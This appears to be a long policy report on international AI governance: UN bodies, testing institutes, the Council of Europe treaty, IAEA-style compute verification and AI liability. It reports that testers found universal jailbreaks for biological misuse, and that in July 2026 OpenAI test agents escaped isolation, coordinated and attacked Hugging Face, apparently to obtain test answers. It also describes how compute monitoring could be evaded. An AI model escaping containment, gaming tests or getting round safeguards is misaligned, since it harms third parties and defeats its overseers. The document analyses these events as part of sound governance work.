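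The second Dialogue may supply some of the missing commitment. Its co-chairs are to hold talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The results will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, in the session that begins in September 2027. In that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies.

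A treaty on frontier AI would be easier than one on climate change in one respect, because very few companies train frontier models, while billions of people and nearly every industry emit carbon dioxide. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, dealt with a similarly small industry. Governments adopted it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. But the chemical companies expected to make money from substitutes for the restricted substances, whereas a frontier developer that stopped training larger models would have no obvious substitute to sell.

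### The network of institutes

Government institutes that test models directly could give the panel some of the evidence it lacks. The United Kingdom set up the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

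In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names that year. The new name reflects what governments with different politics can still agree to do together, which is to measure models' capabilities.

The network's early joint exercises were mainly tests of the testing itself:

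- In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on one of Meta's Llama models, covering general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores.
- In an exercise that they reported in June 2025, members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and human reviewers caught mistakes that automated grading missed.
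- In July 2025 they moved on to agents, and looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. They concentrated on how to run such tests consistently, since settings such as the number of attempts an agent gets can affect the outcome.

These results are modest but useful, because governments need a common way of measuring models before they can agree on a limit. A treaty banning models above a certain score would fail at the first dispute if two institutes could test the same model and get different scores.

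The network has no founding treaty and no power over developers or its own members. The UN panel groups it with other forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The network's work could still become binding through the regulators that use it. The standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, for example, have no legal force, but national regulators write them into rules that banks must obey. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the AI network, has legal powers. If it adopted a test that the network had developed, the companies it supervises would have good reason to use that test.

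### The UK institute: expertise without enforcement

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's technology department. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, nearly three times as many people as the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had last summer. No law requires developers to give it their models. It doesn't certify models as safe, and it can't delay a release.

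Leading companies promised in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute that access. Access improved as the institute showed that its work was useful. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release.

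The institute has also persuaded companies to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI used them to make changes. That December, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning a method that reliably gets around a model's safeguards. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. The institute had still broken the safeguards of every system it had tested.

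A company has reason to accept this kind of help because it gets free work from specialists and avoids an embarrassing failure after release. Those reasons disappear when a fix is expensive or a rival is about to launch. The institute can then warn ministers or publish its concerns, but the company decides what to do. The company also decides how long testers get and whether they see internal models. The British government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

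This record suggests that governments should build expertise before they enforce rules. A regulator would need staff like the institute's to use a power to delay releases well, because otherwise it would have to trust developers' own tests. As with CAISI, companies might cooperate less if the institute became their regulator, so Britain could give enforcement to a separate body that the institute advises.

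### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The first ten signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Norway. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025.

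Signing the convention doesn't oblige a country to carry it out. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that ratify. It had not reached that number of ratifications by the end of 2025.

Countries that do so must make sure AI activities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks throughout a system's life, offer remedies to people whose rights it violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. They report to a conference of the parties. The treaty creates no inspectors, no fines and no court to hear complaints.

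Its exemptions are wide:

- National defense is outside the treaty altogether.
- Countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies not acting for a public authority, a country can choose between applying the treaty's obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

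Under the exception for risky testing, a government would have grounds to treat a test as covered if agents broke out of it and entered another company's systems, because they might expose personal data. But under the option for private companies, the government could respond with light measures of its own. The convention is better suited to regulating a welfare office that uses AI to reject claims than a frontier developer.

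### A regime complex

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy in 2011 as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body above them. AI policy already looks like this. The UN alone has several forums for it, and in July its telecommunications agency helped launch another, the AI for Good Global Commission. There are also two international scientific assessments of AI, the UN panel's and one that grew out of the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. Bengio also leads the second assessment.

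The main argument for this arrangement is speed. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the July summit that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also said groups of countries could act first, as they have on climate change (Donmez). Ten institutes can agree on a test in months. The arrangement also lets other forums continue if one stalls or the United States leaves it.

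Several institutions can also try different rules and compare the results, which a single global rule would not allow. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York will give them 72 hours. After two years, other governments could check whether the shorter deadline led to faster warnings or only to worse reports.

The drawbacks of overlapping institutions are gaps and the freedom to choose the easiest forum. The gaps remain because the institutions often leave out the same things. The UN bodies, the Council of Europe convention and the EU's AI Act all exclude military AI. The convention and the AI Act both have exemptions for research before release, and China's main rules for generative AI don't apply to models that a company keeps to itself. Governments and developers have the same reasons to ask for these exemptions everywhere, so adding another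 forum won't necessarily remove them.

Having several forums favors the governments and companies that can choose among them. The United States belongs to the institutes' network and signed the convention under President Biden, but under President Trump it voted against the UN panel's members. A company that finds the Dialogue's human rights debates uncomfortable can put its effort into the AI for Good commission, which, Stokel-Walker reports, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE but no representatives of civil society. Small countries are at a disadvantage, because a ministry with three AI specialists can't follow talks in Geneva, Strasbourg and Shanghai. The UN panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

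In a 2020 article, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed a single AI organization against a fragmented system. A central body would make it harder to shop for a lenient forum, but it could be slow, and a badly designed one would be difficult to replace. The fragmented system seems better for most uses of AI, since a country with weak rules on hiring software, for example, mainly harms its own residents. But a country's good rules would offer limited protection against catastrophic risk, because one developer in a lenient country could release a model that causes damage everywhere.

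Governments could reduce the gaps without creating a body with authority over the existing ones. They could use the UN panel's definition of loss of control in their incident laws, adopt the network's tests, and accept one another's results. This would work among governments that trust each other's evaluators. It would not show the US and Chinese governments what developers in the other country were training in secret, which is why some people propose an international agency with inspectors.

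## An international agency with powers of inspection

No international body can send inspectors into an AI data center today. Researchers have been designing one since at least 2023, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so that rival governments could check what each other's developers are training. Inspectors could already do part of this work, but the rest depends on technology that engineers have yet to build. The hidden sites an agency would have to find will also get smaller as AI becomes cheaper to train.

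### The proposals

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would establish a scientific view of the risks, much as the UN's panel now tries to do
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance
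- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that lack them
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the models and computing power to work on safety

Only the Governance Organization might need inspectors. Ho and colleagues expect it to have trouble persuading states to join and keeping its standards up to date.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) identifies seven models among 49 proposals for new AI bodies. These bodies would build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute AI's benefits. An inspection agency fits the enforcement model. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who copy decades-old institutions often underestimate how much diplomacy has changed. Governments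 now tend to extend existing bodies instead of founding new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify the countries that met them, while national governments regulated developers. To be certified, a country would need suitable laws and a regulator able to enforce them. It might, for example, have to license the development of any model above 10^24 FLOPs and any data center with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

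Certified countries would enforce the standards by refusing products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and by ending exports of AI chips to those countries. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Governments usually prefer to let somebody else punish a country that breaks an agreement, but these bans would apply automatically unless a government acted to stop them. But if one or two large markets left the system, others would have a reason to drop their bans as well.

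The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee air safety and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to its members. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz give an example in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert essays. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico did not meet the organization's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA also gave Mexico technical help, and Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

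For AI, this design would let national regulators handle company secrets, so no foreign inspector would need to see them. It would also cover models that a developer never sells, because a country's certificate would depend on how the country regulates training.

But Mexico complied because it needed the American market. In AI, the United States has both that market and most of the developers that need checking. If it lost its certificate, other countries would have to give up American AI products, and few would. Customs officers also can't tell whether an uncertified country's model wrote the software in a car. Above all, the system relies on national regulators to check their own companies, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust the other's checks.

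### How the IAEA inspects and reports a breach

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology while keeping it out of weapons. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections. In Microsoft's collection, Trevor Findlay calls safeguards "the most radical impingement on national sovereignty yet devised".

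A country starts by declaring what nuclear material it has, how much and where. Suppose it declares 200 used fuel assemblies in a storage pool. Inspectors count them, install cameras and seal whatever nobody should open before the next visit. When they return, they check the seals, watch the video and count again. Analysts in Vienna compare the declaration with satellite images, public information and, in extreme cases, intelligence from member governments.

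If assemblies are missing and the country can't explain why, the director general takes the case to the agency's 35-member board. The board can declare a violation by a simple majority, and no country has a veto. It can then report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize military force.

The board has reported Iraq, North Korea and Iran to the UN Security Council. Reporting a country doesn't always make it comply. North Korea left the agency in 1994 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors also missed a secret Iraqi weapons program until 1991, largely because they visited only the sites Iraq declared. The agency then negotiated an Additional Protocol that gives it wider access. A large majority of countries have adopted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

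*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes AI counterparts to several of these methods. A chip registry would serve the same purpose as nuclear accounting, and power monitoring, like environmental sampling, could reveal undeclared activity. Both industries also depend on expensive equipment from a few suppliers. But chips emit no radiation that border guards could detect, and model weights, unlike plutonium, can be stolen by copying.

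The political differences matter more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five official nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to accept safeguards, so the IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb. An AI agency would have to check the two leading AI powers. If it found a breach, it could do little through the Security Council, where both have vetoes. An AI treaty would therefore need penalties that other members could impose without the Council, such as the trade bans in Trager and colleagues' plan.

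Findlay also warns against letting a single country block the arrangement. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can take effect only after every country on a fixed list has ratified it. Some haven't, so the treaty's organization still can't inspect the site of a suspected test. He thinks starting with most of the main powers is better than waiting for all of them. But an AI agreement without either the United States or China would leave out much of what it was supposed to control.

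### Checking a limit on training

A treaty might ban any training run above 10^26 FLOPs unless its members approve it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such a limit into three tasks. An agency has to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, find chips that are already hidden, and make sure monitored chips do only permitted work.

**Chip registries.** A registry would give every advanced AI chip a number and record its owner and location until it is destroyed. This is practical because TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The agency could check a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds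 must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips missing. Smuggling adds to the problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up.

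**Data-center monitoring.** Researchers often measure a site's size in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building that small. In one test, a program that searches satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

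Electricity records provide another clue, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night. Cloud companies can see more, because they know how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how the chips are connected. Software has used this kind of data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works on customers who try to disguise their work. This approach also doesn't help with a developer that owns its data centers.

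**Checks on training runs.** A developer could save a copy of its model at regular intervals during training and give the agency a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that inspectors could detect any later changes. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next and check whether the result matched the saved copy.

Suppose a training run lasts 100 days, and on ten of them the developer secretly uses the chips for a banned model and invents the records. If inspectors rerun ten days chosen at random, they have about a 67% chance of including at least one day with false records, using a tenth of the original computation. They would need the developer's data and weights, so they might have to rerun the training on computers that both sides trust. No provably secure method yet works at the scale of a frontier model.

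Meters built into chips could count operations continuously. A government could tamper with a few of its own chips, but opening thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore thinks the meters need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, like a broken IAEA seal.

Inspectors could compare the chips in a data center with the registry, install cameras and power meters, and trace the network cables without reading any code. The agency could do this with a manageable staff. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. If two inspectors spent a week at each of 1,000 sites four times a year, the agency would need 200 inspectors working 40 weeks each, about as many as the IAEA has. Finding skilled people whom both governments trusted would be harder than paying them.

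**Whistleblowers.** A secret project with 10,000 chips needs electricians, network engineers and researchers, any of whom might report it. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers. But smaller sites employ fewer potential witnesses, and anyone who reported a state project in China, or a classified one in the United States, would risk prison. A treaty would need to give inspectors the right to interview staff in private, and might have to offer witnesses asylum.

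Ansari has rated 20 technical methods for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The table gives the ratings for the main ones.

| Method | Rating by Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centers | Works today | Takes many staff and can't watch continuously |
| Power monitoring | Works today for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Cloud company records | Work today | Don't cover developers' own data centers |
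| Chip registry | Possible soon | Chips already sold |
| Location checks by software | Possible soon | Someone might build equipment to fool them |
| Checks on training runs by repeating them | Need research | No secure method at full scale |
| Meters and off-switches in chips | Need research | Older chips don't have them |
| Chips that need several governments' approval for a large run | Speculative | No prototype |

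The ratings are one researcher's judgment of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari estimates that the most important methods would take six to eight years or more in total, so a treaty that depended on them would be unlikely to work before 2032.

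Governments could verify a complete halt to training at large known data centers sooner than they could verify a rule that permits some training and forbids the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't be sure what a monitored data center is doing, somebody can cut its power, and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. But governments would be least willing to sign a treaty that required a halt.

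### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the amount of compute below which a policy stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would cost more as the compute limit fell, but neither would become impossible at any particular level.

If training a model with a banned capability takes 10^26 FLOPs today, and better algorithms cut this to a third every year, the requirement after *t* years is 10^26 ÷ 3^*t*. It reaches 10^24 when 3^*t* = 100, which gives *t* = log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. The assumed rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate and to the tenfold fall every two years that Ho and colleagues cite.

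The table converts this into hardware, on the assumption that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that the run lasts 100 days.

| Years from now | FLOPs required | H100s required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hidden sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s and much harder to find below that. In this example, the required site shrinks below that threshold after about one year, long before the requirement falls to 10^24 FLOPs. A government willing to let the run last a full year would need only about 7,900 H100s now, which is already below the threshold.

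The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But it applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hiding even a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible.

Other trends make cheating easier. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, so a secret project may not need one large building. Chipmaking could also spread to more countries, which would make a registry harder to run. Ansari thinks these changes could remove the current leverage over chip supply by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. That would leave little or no time to make everyone install reliable meters once they are available.

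Treaty drafters disagree about how to respond. Of the eight proposals, two would ban training above 10^27 FLOPs and another above 10^25. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban it above 10^24 and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That limit would last longer, but satellites can't find 16 chips, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the registry. An agreement could also slow the fall shown in the table by restricting research into more efficient algorithms. But researchers can carry algorithms in their heads, so that restriction would be even harder to enforce.

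An agency could enforce a slowdown of the leading developers much more easily than a ban on a capability that could kill millions of people. The largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts, so a hidden 10-megawatt site would have far less computing power. Its owner might reproduce an older model but couldn't easily overtake the leading developers. Governments could tolerate some cheating at that scale under a slowdown, but not under a ban.

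### Votes and money

Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful states more influence: weighted votes, permanent seats on the board, and decisions by consensus, which in practice favors them. These arrangements are less fair, but powerful states might not join without them. The IAEA has a form of permanent seat, since it reserves places on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

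Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites, weighted each member's vote by its investment, which depended on how much it used the network. The United States began with 61% of the votes. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40%, and important decisions normally needed at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes between them. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik, which gave each state one vote.

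To compare the two systems, suppose an AI agency has 50 members, with the United States and China each paying 30% of the costs and the other 48 sharing the rest equally.

| | One state, one vote | Votes by contribution, two-thirds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group that can pass a decision | 26 states, which might pay only 22% of the costs | The United States, China and eight others |
| Can one of the two powers block a decision? | Only with 24 allies | With five allies |
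| Can the other 48 decide without the two powers? | Yes | No |

If every member had an equal vote, small states could send inspectors into American and Chinese data centers against the wishes of both governments, so neither government would join. If votes were weighted by contribution, the United States and China could each probably find five allies to help block an inspection. The agency could avoid both problems by using weighted votes for budgets and standards but not for inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a surprise inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That rule makes an inspection hard to block, though no government had requested one by the end of 2025.

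Funding would be less of a problem. The IAEA's regular budget for 2022–23 was about $420 million, according to Microsoft's collection. Members contribute roughly in line with their national income, and the United States provides up to a quarter. An AI agency could instead charge owners a fee for each registered chip. A yearly fee of about $21 on each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would raise as much as the IAEA's budget, and would be small compared with the price of a single H100, which is tens of thousands of dollars. Charging owners would also stop any one government from crippling the agency by refusing to pay.

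### A joint laboratory on the CERN model

Some researchers would rather have governments do AI research together than inspect one another. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments created in 1954. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, each member state sends two delegates, one for the government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. By sharing the cost, the members built machines that none could have afforded alone.

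Supporters disagree about what a "CERN for AI" should do. Some want it to study safety and produce tests, auditing tools and data that private companies have little reason to pay for. It would also give talented researchers an alternative to working for those companies. Others want it to build frontier models itself, so that the most powerful systems would be in public hands.

Critics have good arguments against both versions. A safety laboratory would need developers to give it access to their models, and they might refuse or fear that copies would leak. Chatham House and Ho et al. also worry that a laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see the newest systems and influence how developers build them. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist who supports the idea, replies that no single company or country can do enough of this research. But the institutes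 that governments already have could do much of it if they shared more computing power.

A laboratory that built frontier models would be far more expensive. CERN spends somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $900 billion. Big scientific projects are also slow. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's largest accelerator over a decade. Data centers take less time because engineers can add chips in stages, but member governments would still have to agree on where to build them and who could use the results.

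A joint laboratory wouldn't end the race unless its members stopped training frontier models elsewhere, and they would need inspectors to verify that. The laboratory makes more sense as a reward for accepting inspections. Findlay thinks the IAEA succeeded partly because it offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting safeguards. An AI agency could offer its members computing time and access to advanced models on similar terms. The offer would appeal more to Kenya or Indonesia than to the United States and China, which already have both.

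### Would the United States and China admit inspectors?

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. The next exchange was due by November.

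An incident channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick message could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But the channel relies on each side to tell the truth about its own accidents, and it gives neither side a right to inspect anything.

The two governments have shown little interest in limits since the summit. Trump said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and AP. China has invited the United States to join WAICO, which has no inspectors. The EU is pressing for a global agreement but has few frontier developers of its own that it could offer to restrain in exchange.

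Some of the companies have asked for more than their governments have offered. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

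The companies' support removes one obstacle, since American officials can no longer assume that industry would unite against any limit. It also deserves some suspicion, because a company that leads the field benefits if everyone slows down together. None of these executives can make promises for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Evaluators inside American companies could still help with a treaty by developing methods that international inspectors could use later. They could also learn how to measure automated AI research, which California has proposed capping and which satellites and chip registries cannot distinguish from other computing.

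The strongest objection is that neither the United States nor China would let inspectors near its best technology. Data centers may hold military work as well as commercial secrets, and inspectors could be spies. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. Building the checks into chips doesn't solve the political problem, because American companies design the leading chips, and China and other importers would fear that the US government could switch theirs off. Proposals to require several governments' consent before a shutdown would reduce that fear, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

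Gomes is more optimistic. Chipmakers would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and the US government already attaches conditions to chip exports. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, which shows that Washington will bargain over access to chips. But China wants to make its own chips, and as they improve, it has less reason to accept American ones with a monitor inside. A workable treaty would have to put equivalent monitors in both countries' chips and let each side examine the other's design.

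Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can agree to inspections. The Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspections for decades as a cover for spying. But under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, it let American inspectors live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to reveal how its missiles worked. An AI treaty could begin similarly, with inspectors who count chips and read power meters but never see a model. Two governments could try this at one data center each before creating an agency or inviting other countries to join.

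That precedent also shows that moving from a hotline to inspections can take decades. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the 1987 treaty 24 years later. If the incident channel of September 2026 led to an inspection treaty at the same pace, that treaty would be signed in 2050.

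## AI systems as actors: courts, liability and legal status

Courts can deal with AI without a new statute or treaty, because the general law on negligence, nuisance and fraud already applies to AI companies. But a court can act only after somebody sues, and it usually looks for a person or company that did something wrong. An AI agent can cause harm that no human ordered or wanted. In its lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, California is asking a court to decide what a developer owes the public when that happens.

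### The attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts how the agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and said they had gained access to five customer datasets.

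On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its tests closely.

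Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. The law of public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both claims concern OpenAI's own decisions, so the state doesn't have to prove that an AI system intended anything.

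There is some precedent for using nuisance law in this way. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home use when they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states have applied nuisance law more narrowly. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, ruling that the state's nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of opioids.

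The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the judge counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. Penalties for the misleading statements could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

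A court order could change OpenAI's behavior more than a penalty would. The judge could require better isolation of test systems or years of outside monitoring, which would amount to regulations for one company. But the judge would have to reach a decision first, so a court order could not replace the emergency shutdown orders that California is considering.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can still be careless. No court has ruled on the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

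### Why nobody has been charged with hacking

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If no human directed the attack, prosecution would be difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer and knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

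Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both Ohm and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thinks developers' defense will weaken because, after several such attacks, they can no longer claim not to know what their agents might do.

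Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that prosecutors could use the reckless damage section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that section requires an intentional break-in, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Victims can also sue under the act, but not over negligently designed software. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the act to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), a report published on a small AI news site.

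Hugging Face could have brought an ordinary negligence claim, but its chief executive said in late July that it would not sue for the time being. It would have had to show what reasonable care in testing a frontier model requires, and that OpenAI fell short. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, thinks this would be hard, because the developer holds the evidence and even developers can't verify that a model will behave as intended. Later victims should find it easier to show that a developer could have foreseen an attack. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has also barred developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though a victim must still prove the rest of the case.

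### Product, agent or person

Courts and legislatures could treat an AI system as a product for which its maker is liable, as an agent whose principal is responsible for its acts, or as a legal person with duties of its own. The table applies each treatment to the July attack.

| | Product | Agent of a principal | Legal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays Hugging Face? | OpenAI, as the maker | OpenAI, as the principal | The AI system, if it has money or insurance |
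| What must Hugging Face prove? | A defect that caused its loss | An act that would be wrongful for a human, done in pursuit of the assigned task | A breach of the system's own legal duty |
| Whom can a court order to stop? | OpenAI | OpenAI | The system, though somebody else would have to carry out the order |
| What stands in the way? | OpenAI was testing the models, not selling them | The law doesn't recognize wrongful acts by software | AI systems have no such status and own nothing |

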